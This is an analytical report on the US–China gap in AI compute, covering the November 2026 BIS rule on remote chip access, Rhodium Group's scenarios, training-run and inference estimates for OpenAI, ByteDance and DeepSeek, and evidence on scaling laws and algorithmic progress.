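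The rule took effect on publication, but it is an interim final rule, so BIS can revise it after public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, to get a licence. If they don't, they face "future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new chips.

Lawyers may challenge parts of the new rule. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export regulations don't cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position without fully reversing it, by regulating the chips and their end use instead of the cloud service. BIS's argument seems weakest where a data centre already owns its chips and only changes tenants, since nothing has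 crossed a border. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals "contestable".

Congress could give the restrictions a firmer legal basis. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but the bill isn't law yet. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including the MATCH Act, which aims to keep restricted chipmaking tools out of Chinese factories. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and would then have to be reintroduced.

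### Enforcement and China's response

Before the rule came out, Nvidia had already told its cloud partners abroad that at least 51% of their business must be non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Suppliers have reacted quickly since then. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia has asked manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. They add that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have put loans for such projects on hold.

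This is good evidence that the rule will slow new projects, at least for a few months, but much weaker evidence that Chinese companies will lose compute they already rent, because their providers have until February to apply for licences. The recommender exception also gives some of those providers a reason to claim they don't need one.

The US government's enforcement record is mixed. On November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing Nvidia chips, and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. But according to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and the listing stalled for months. BIS can also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or new licence requirements,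 but it is too early to tell whether it will.

China objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the US persists (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026) and accused Washington of departing from what Trump and Xi had agreed. The two presidents met in Shenzhen days later, so the threat may have been partly a negotiating position. Still, Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to be one of the main things keeping the US from fully enforcing its controls.

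### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group models two directions for US policy. In the first, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraw the H200 licences. Withdrawing the licences would reverse the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials consider H200 exports case by case instead of refusing them by default.

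Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. The table gives the US lead and, in brackets, the compute available to Chinese firms as a percentage of the compute located in the US.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through US cloud companies | 7× (14%) | 5× (20%) | 3× (33%) |
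| Strict enforcement | 12× (8%) | 17× (6%) | 5× (20%) |

Under strict enforcement, the US lead in compute doubles from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. This requires the American stock to double in a year while the Chinese stock stays the same, which can happen even if China keeps the chips already smuggled in. For the Chinese stock to stay the same, Chinese companies would have to lose enough rented compute to cancel out whatever Huawei adds, which is plausible given the size of ByteDance's cluster alone.

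Chinese access to chips through US cloud companies would narrow the American lead more slowly. The US is building so much that it would still reach 7 times China's compute in 2027, and the lead would start to fall only after that. The figures for this scenario may also overstate the US lead somewhat, because Rhodium Group's method could count chips that a Chinese company rents in Texas for both countries.

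With strict enforcement of export controls and weak domestic production, China would have 6% as much compute as the United States by 2030. Either access to American chips or strong domestic production would raise that to 20%, and both together would raise it to 33%.

On current evidence, the weak case seems more likely than strong production. Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei's output using Chinese memory will be only 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, which would leave two years to catch up. Memory production could still grow faster than expected once CXMT has learned to make HBM with good yields.

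Both scenarios assume that the US stops smuggling and unregulated renting. The first depends on this because Chinese companies would have little reason to pay for monitored access through US cloud companies if they could rent the same chips more freely in Malaysia. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is between the two, with the US enforcing its rules inconsistently and getting little in return for relaxing them.

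### Do tighter controls preserve the lead?

Supporters of controls argue that every advanced chip China gets adds to its total compute. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Although the H200 is an older chip, IFP estimates that Chinese labs could use chips of its generation to build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more, and it expects the Chinese state to pay part of the difference.

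Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of tighter controls, argues that they push China to develop its own chips sooner and throw away the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a related reason why the US left cloud access open for so long: it let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing and threaten to cut them off later. The US has no such leverage over chips that China has already imported, because it can't switch them off.

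Both sides have a lot to gain from winning this argument. China once provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, and Nvidia now expects no data centre revenue from there. Anthropic, which wants Washington to close the remaining loopholes, competes with Chinese labs for customers. It also spends billions on short-term compute, so it may benefit if Chinese tenants have to give up theirs. These interests are a good reason to look at what China has done when the US relaxed its controls, though they don't make either argument wrong.

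So far, China has pursued self-reliance whether or not it could buy American chips. It restricted H20 imports after the US lifted its export restrictions, and it has admitted about 2% of the H200s that the US permitted. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), given to a US congressional commission in April, attributes this to a policy of promoting domestic suppliers even if that causes shortages, and to fear that the US could cut off supplies in a crisis. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a two-track policy: officials have told labs to run their models on Chinese chips but are considering H200s for advanced research, and they have told chip factories to buy half of their equipment from Chinese makers.

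This is a serious problem for Huang's argument, since China can't become dependent on chips it refuses to import. Beijing may well have become so cautious only because earlier US controls showed how unreliable American supplies were. But relaxing the controls again wouldn't restore its trust, particularly after the US reversed its policy on the H20 and the H200 within two years.

The opposite view has a stronger case for rented chips. Chinese companies rented them eagerly, and Beijing encouraged these companies to keep their Nvidia chips abroad. The US had some leverage here, and it has just used it. If Chinese labs now move to Huawei's chips, Huawei's software should improve faster. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, already describes Huawei as central to the options Chinese developers have left.

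More customers won't quickly increase Huawei's chip output, though, because it can already sell nearly everything it makes, and its output depends on memory and on machines that it can't import. Shortages encourage investment, as CXMT's early start on HBM shows. But memory was already very scarce before November, and a new production line takes time to build and more time to run well.

Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of the worst case for supporters of controls, in which strict enforcement makes Chinese chip production succeed and continued US sales would have kept it weak. The US lead in 2030 is then 5 times under either policy, but in 2027 it is 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times with access. On these numbers, controls leave the US lead no smaller in 2030, even if they cause the self-reliance that Huang fears. The disadvantage would come afterwards, when China had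 a strong chip industry and the US had no access left to withdraw.

How much a larger lead in 2027 matters therefore depends partly on whether AI will soon speed up AI research so much that an early lead becomes decisive, as many supporters of export controls believe. Some critics doubt that compute is so important. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese labs are adapting to their shortage by making their models more efficient. Brookings adds that Chinese policymakers care less about a race to the most powerful model, where it thinks the American advantage in spending could be decisive, than about efficiency, adoption and using AI in the rest of the economy.

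## What can each side train and run with this compute?

OpenAI could probably use a fifth of its chips to train a model with about 13 times the compute of the largest known training run. ByteDance could slightly exceed that run with a fifth of the chips in its biggest cluster. DeepSeek would probably fall short of it even with all its chips. The gap is smaller for serving users, partly because American companies also run Chinese models on their own chips.

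### The training-run calculation

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

A B300 does about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits. In a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, each chip would contribute about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, and 100,000 chips would contribute about 1.4 × 10²⁷.

The table applies these assumptions to three developers. OpenAI's compute stock is the middle of the range given earlier, and ByteDance's counts only its largest rented cluster. DeepSeek's is a guess, because the number of Nvidia chips it uses isn't public. Its founder says its Huawei chips are equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips.

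| Developer | Chips (B300e) | Run on 10% of chips | Run on 20% | Run on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.4 million | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| ByteDance | 250,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| DeepSeek | 20,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

These examples illustrate what the chips allow, and none of the three companies has announced such a run. The size of a run depends as much on the share of its chips a company uses as on how many it has. If ByteDance put half of its cluster into one model, OpenAI could match that run with about 5% of its own chips, but it would have no compute advantage unless it used more.

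A utilisation of 35% is fairly optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training. Cunningham's estimate that 50,000 GB300s could pre-train Kimi K3 in five days implies about 22%. At that rate, every figure in the table would be more than a third lower. Utilisation is lower still on Huawei's chips. By Cunningham's figures, 27,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 90 days for a K3-sized run, so DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would manage only 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

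OpenAI's run on a fifth of its chips would take about a billion chip-hours. At $4 an hour, roughly the top of the range for long-term Blackwell contracts in 2025, it would cost $4.1 billion, or 8% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute this year. ByteDance's run would cost about $430 million and DeepSeek's $35 million.

### The largest runs so far

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The table compares this run with other large runs, using estimates from Epoch AI and Cunningham.

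| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative comparison with other models |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Model size and training data |
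| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Model size and assumed training data |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Model size and training data |

The largest American run in this table is 14 times the largest Chinese one, which is close to the tenfold gap in chips. But the estimates are rough. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it overestimated one DeepSeek model's compute more than fourfold.

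American labs have probably done larger runs since Grok 4. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, estimates that the best models of late 2025 used 10 to 25 times the pre-training compute of the original GPT-4, or 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, plus a similar effort in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Indiana site had 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and half of them could have done 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly estimates that 10²⁷ FLOP requires at least 200,000 GPUs. Anthropic therefore had the hardware for a run of that size in 2026, but that doesn't establish whether it did one.

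The Chinese runs look small partly because of how labs design the models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion for each token, because it sends the token through just 16 of its 896 groups of weights, called experts. If it used all its weights, training on the same data would have taken about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's training took. A FLOP count measures the arithmetic done in training, which isn't the same as the model's size or capability.

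Even so, these runs are far smaller than the best-supplied Chinese companies could do. Under the 90-day assumptions, training K3 needed only about 1,800 B300s. Moonshot has fewer chips than ByteDance. ByteDance's large cluster was only due to reach full size this summer, so models trained on it may not be out yet.

Published model weights now provide some evidence of which chips Chinese labs use. Before training starts, a lab fills a model with random numbers, and different chips generate slightly different ones. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovers traces of these starting values from the weights. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026 match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies match its older Hopper chips. Unemployment Labs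 reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

This is strong evidence that the labs had access to Blackwells. It is weaker evidence that they trained their models on them, because a lab could generate the starting values on one machine and train the model on others. It also doesn't show how many Blackwells the labs had, or whether the chips were smuggled or rented.

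### The next two model generations

The table projects both generations from the chip stocks of late 2026 and late 2027, again assuming that a fifth of the chips run for 90 days at 35% utilisation. The 5 million B300e for OpenAI in late 2027 is roughly what its power forecast implies. The Chinese rows are scenarios because China's chip stocks depend heavily on US policy.

| Developer | Late 2026 stock | Late 2027 stock |
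|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, growing to 5 million B300e | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| ByteDance, keeping its cluster but adding nothing | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
| ByteDance, doubling its stock | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| DeepSeek, doubling its stock | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

ByteDance could also lose its rented cluster under the November rule. If it replaced the cluster with 81,000 Ascend 950DTs, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, it could do a training run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, based on Cunningham's figures. That is a tenth of what ByteDance could do with a fifth of its Nvidia cluster.

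The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the end of 2026, close to OpenAI's figure in the table. But it gives 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the end of 2027, and OpenAI's number of chips won't grow that quickly. To stay on the trend, OpenAI would have to put about 35% of its chips into one run, train for longer, or use faster, lower-precision arithmetic. If the lower precision doesn't harm the model, training at 4 bits could help a lot, since a B300 is nearly three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8.

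Labs release models some time after they get the chips to train them. A 90-day training run that starts now on OpenAI's current chips would end in March 2027, and the lab would still have to refine and test the model. Most models trained on the hardware available in late 2027 will therefore come out in 2028.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP now takes about 7,400 B300s for 90 days. Only xAI had clearly exceeded that level by early 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would be above it by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If DeepSeek has the guessed stock of 20,000 B300e, it could do a run of this size in 90 days with a little over a third of its chips.

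### Why labs don't put all their chips into one run

A lab that used every chip for a three-month training run would have to turn away its customers during that time. Inference already took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released.

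Most of the rest probably went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. Labs test new methods in small runs first because mistakes in large runs are expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a big run, Transformer reports. Grok 4 may have been scaled up before its algorithms were ready. It had more pre-training data than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than smaller ones, which some observers blame on a lack of algorithmic improvements.

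Two Chinese labs had to disclose their research spending when they went public, which allows a comparison.

| Lab | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that probably took about 40% of its training compute. Without the Hailuo models, its share would be about 12%. The figures measure spending, and final runs use chips more fully than experiments do, so the final runs' share of the actual computation should be higher. Still, three very different companies spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

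Anthropic appears to divide its compute similarly to OpenAI. It expected to spend $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses, according to Epoch AI. The training figure, which presumably includes experiments, is about 60% of what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute that year.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the assumption that a lab uses a fifth of its chips for a very large training run. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to research and a tenth of that to final training runs, those runs take 5% of its chip time over a year. One 90-day run on a fifth of its chips also takes about 5%. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a lab that does one such run a year, but too high for a lab that does several.

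### Reinforcement learning

The formula works best for pre-training, but labs now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in mathematics, programming or other work, usually many times each. A program or another model grades the attempts, and the lab adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely.

In reinforcement learning, most of the chip time goes to generating attempts, which is inference, so memory bandwidth often limits the chips and utilisation is low. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, 100,000 B300s would do 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, less than a third of what they could do in pre-training. Two models trained with the same total FLOP can therefore need very different numbers of chips, depending on how much of that training is reinforcement learning.

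Huawei's Ascend chips are relatively good at inference, which helps Chinese labs with reinforcement learning. A lab can pre-train a model on its Nvidia chips and then use Ascend chips to generate and grade attempts. The lab still has to update the weights, which Nvidia's chips are better suited to. It also has to make its software run on both kinds of chip, which can introduce small numerical differences between the model that makes the attempts and the one that learns from them.

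### One site or several?

In pre-training, all the chips work on the same model and have to combine their results after every step. When a run covers several sites, each site can process a different part of the data, and the sites then exchange their proposed changes to the weights. For LongCat 2.0, these changes fill about 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits per weight. Sending them takes about two minutes over one 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is much too slow if a step takes ten seconds, but just over a second over a hundred links.

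Developers can train a model across several sites if enough fibre connects them. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. OpenAI may well need to do it again to train a model on a fifth of its chips. That is about 1.2 million H100e, while its largest dedicated site, in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 1.0 million in November, according to Epoch AI. The largest AI data centre of any company now has 1.5 million H100e, enough for a run of 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP if one developer used all of it.

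Chinese developers are less likely to reach this limit, because they have fewer chips to combine. ByteDance's illustrative run needs 50,000 B300e, which its rented cluster could easily supply. Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China has about 130,000 H100e, or 52,000 B300e, so it could support a run of the same size if Alibaba used it for nothing else.

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across sites. Many copies of the model can make attempts independently, and the lab only has to collect the results and send out new weights from time to time. A two-minute transfer matters little if it happens once an hour. So small sites that are useless for pre-training can still contribute, including Chinese rentals below the limit in the November rule.

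A lab can also get more from the same chips by training for longer. The length of the largest runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. But a lab that waits can start with better chips and methods, and its run eventually overtakes one that started earlier. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the largest runs will reach this limit around 2027. A nine-month run on a fifth of ByteDance's cluster would reach 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly a third of the compute in OpenAI's 90-day run, but would take half a year longer.

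### How many users and agents can a lab serve?

To run a finished model, a lab needs enough memory to hold its weights. At 8 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes, which takes 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each or 16 B200s with 180 gigabytes each, based on SemiAnalysis' specifications. The chips also need room for the context of every conversation. An AI agent that works on a large program for hours may have a very long context, which takes up much more memory than a short question. Longer contexts leave room for fewer users per batch, so the chips produce fewer tokens each time they read the weights.

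The hardware can therefore determine which model a lab offers. In 2025, the independent analyst Vladimir Nesov predicted that OpenAI would keep the fairly small GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, whose combined memory makes large models cheaper to serve. A bigger model might come out earlier, but only with high prices or strict limits on use.

Memory also makes older chips more useful than their arithmetic speed suggests. IFP estimates that H200s perform about as well per dollar as Blackwells in many inference workloads, though Blackwells are up to five times better in the workloads that suit them most.

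DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips show what a small stock can do. Cunningham estimates that they could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, DeepSeek's larger model, after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. With mostly the smaller V4 Flash, they could process 11 to 17 trillion. These totals include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. DeepSeek's paid services seem to need about 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the chips could probably handle them, but that estimate of demand excludes its free chatbot.

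Suppose an agent processes 10 million tokens a day, most of them text it rereads as it works. DeepSeek's Huawei chips could process 4 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, enough to run 400,000 such agents. Half of OpenAI's compute is equivalent to about 300 times as many Huawei chips, so it could run around 120 million agents on the same model. The real number would be much smaller, because OpenAI's best models probably need more compute to run and it also has to serve about a billion users.

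A lab can also use these agents for its own research. If AI does a growing share of AI development, the amount of inference compute a lab has affects how soon its next model arrives, and the lab gives up more research progress when it sells compute to customers.

### Shortages on both sides

Neither side has enough compute to meet demand. In April, the big American cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion this year, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry still wasn't buying enough. Falling costs hadn't eased the shortage, because use was growing faster. The shortage was most visible at Anthropic. Its chief executive said in the spring that rapid growth had greatly increased its need for compute, and Parekh describes the shortage as holding that growth back. Anthropic then rented Colossus 1 from a competitor.

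Supply is responding, with Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubling between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those third-quarter shipments are more than twice the compute Huawei will make in all of 2026.

Chinese labs have fewer ways to buy more compute when they run short. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Kyle Chan attributed their lack of compute to both export controls and limited capital, and said start-ups suffer most. By early November, supply was running short from two of their main sources of Nvidia chips, overseas rentals and less powerful cards that comply with US rules. A B300 rack cost $2.8 million on the black market, Downing reports.

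Chinese labs have responded by reducing the hardware needed to serve their models. Chan describes new designs for attention, the part of a model that draws on earlier text, which reduce the arithmetic and memory that a long context requires. These designs let a lab serve more people with the same chips, but American labs can use them too, especially when Chinese labs publish the details.

The November rule may move some compute from Chinese customers to American ones. According to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026), data centres in Asia are now looking for US buyers, and B300 rents have fallen. This suggests Chinese demand had been supporting prices in the region. Both countries may still be short of compute, since American labs can't always use a distant site at short notice and Chinese labs may no longer be allowed to use one.

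### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese labs don't need to own or rent the chips that serve their open-weight models, because other companies can run the models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Most of the world's AI chips are therefore potentially available to run Chinese models, and a chip shortage in China needn't stop these models from spreading elsewhere.

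Bresnick sees a contradiction in US policy, because Washington wants the world to use American chips and models, but exporting the chips also helps Chinese models gain users. The November rule does little to change that, since an American company that runs DeepSeek's model in Malaysia isn't a Chinese customer.

Having other providers run their open-weight models is much less useful to the Chinese labs than having the chips would be. The providers keep most of the revenue, and the labs can't use those chips for experiments or training. The arrangement also doesn't help a company serve models whose weights it keeps private. But it gives the labs a large user base that they couldn't serve on their own, and it leaves their scarce chips free for research.

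## How much does more compute improve AI models?

With the same methods, a lab that trains a model with ten times as much compute can expect it to score roughly 8 to 15 points higher on Epoch AI's main index of ability. The best models currently gain that much in seven to thirteen months. Better methods have probably contributed about as much to progress as extra compute. But labs also need compute to find and test those methods, so a compute lead may improve models by more than larger training runs alone would.

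### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Researchers measure its error as a loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. As training compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

loss = L₀ + k ÷ C^α

C is the training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of small runs. L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 1.9. The example below uses that value and an α of 0.15, which is about what DeepMind's Chinchilla study implied in 2022. It also assumes that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP ends with a loss 0.20 above L₀.

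| Training FLOP | Loss above L₀ | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.20 | 2.10 | 12.2% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.14 | 2.04 | 13.0% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.10 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.07 | 1.97 | 13.9% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining excess, so a lab needs about a hundred times as much compute to halve the excess.

The last column hardly changes, but a model trained with a hundred times as much compute is usually far more useful. Loss is an average over all tokens, so the few tokens that determine whether a proof or a program is correct barely affect it. Small gains in reliability also compound over a long task. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 61%.

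Epoch AI measures ability more directly with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares models' ECI scores with their training compute and finds a rise of about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Models with more compute also tend to be newer, so some of those 15 points could come from better methods. Comparing models from the same family, which differ mainly in size, helps separate the two effects. In Epoch AI's data, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 used ten times as much compute as the 7-billion-weight version and scored 15 points higher. The largest version of Llama 3.1 used fifty times as much compute as the smallest but scored only 14 points higher, or about 8 points per tenfold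 increase. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which probably held back the largest version, but diminishing returns from compute could also explain the smaller gain.

### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If a lab uses five times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown 15-fold, or 50-fold if the new methods need only a tenth as much.

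Researchers call these efficiency gains algorithmic progress, though they also come from better training data. There are two common ways to estimate them. One is to choose a level of ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it has fallen. The other is to fit a statistical model to the compute, ability and release date of many AI models.

For some time, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was about threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Newer studies use broader measures of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind the ECI, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used the length of tasks models can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked only at the models that reached each level of ability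 with the least compute so far.

| Source | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI's overall best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | 60× | |

The ranges are very wide, partly because most labs no longer disclose their training compute. The statistical models also assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Correcting for this might make the 2024 estimate up to nine times slower. Tracing one level of ability can also give a rate that is far too high. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 244-million-fold gain per year.

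*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates that agree on a halving time of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

Measuring progress against fixed targets gives lower figures. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on exam questions, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

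Compute efficiency can improve much faster when a lab is catching up. Kimi K3 came out a year after Grok 4, used about a twentieth of the compute, and scores 10 points higher on the ECI. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, that is a roughly hundredfold gain in efficiency in one year. But K3's compute figure covers only pre-training, and a lab that follows others can learn from their models.

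The ECI provides another rough check. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since late 2024. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 8 to 15 points, effective compute grew 9- to 56-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, better methods account for the remaining factor of 2 to 11. Epoch AI's guess of tenfold is near the top of this range, but it would fit better if training compute has grown more slowly since 2025, as Epoch AI suspects.

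### Where the gains come from

The designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are far too similar to explain a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. The models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

Better data is one explanation. Labs used to train on fairly raw web text. Now they filter it heavily, add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want, and pay billions of dollars for data and practice tasks. Some of the synthetic text comes from stronger models, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with 3% of the training compute. Someone has to train the larger model first, but compute estimates usually leave that training out, so distillation looks like a large saving.

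The other explanation is that some methods help much more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models of up to 29 million weights with both modern and older methods. They removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains.

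By contrast, the gain from switching to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, grew with compute. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy target, and only 1/29 to reach a harder one. At the compute levels of the largest models of 2017, its estimated advantage was about 77-fold.

They then extrapolated to 2023. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both produce larger efficiency gains with more compute. Much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from labs buying more chips and getting more out of a few old ideas. The 2024 study concluded that this kind of effect was negligible, but compute grew every year,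 so it is hard to separate this effect from that of new ideas using data on past models.

This is good evidence that some algorithmic progress depends on scale, but weak evidence of how much. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to around 10²³. They also left out most improvements in data and all of post-training. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern could also arise because labs expect to have more compute every year, so they look for methods that benefit from it. If chips became scarce, labs might find methods that work well without additional compute.

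For now, this pattern benefits whoever has the most chips, because if two labs know the same methods, the one with more compute gets a larger efficiency gain from them.

### Does a compute lead count twice?

Compute could also help a lab discover better methods, because researchers have to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of innovation for this:

rate of improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

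A is the efficiency of the lab's methods and E is the compute it spends on experiments. A larger β means new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. If compute keeps growing steadily, A eventually becomes proportional to E raised to the power λ/β. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95. In the same estimate, researchers' labour has about two thirds of the weight in producing new ideas, and experiments have one third.

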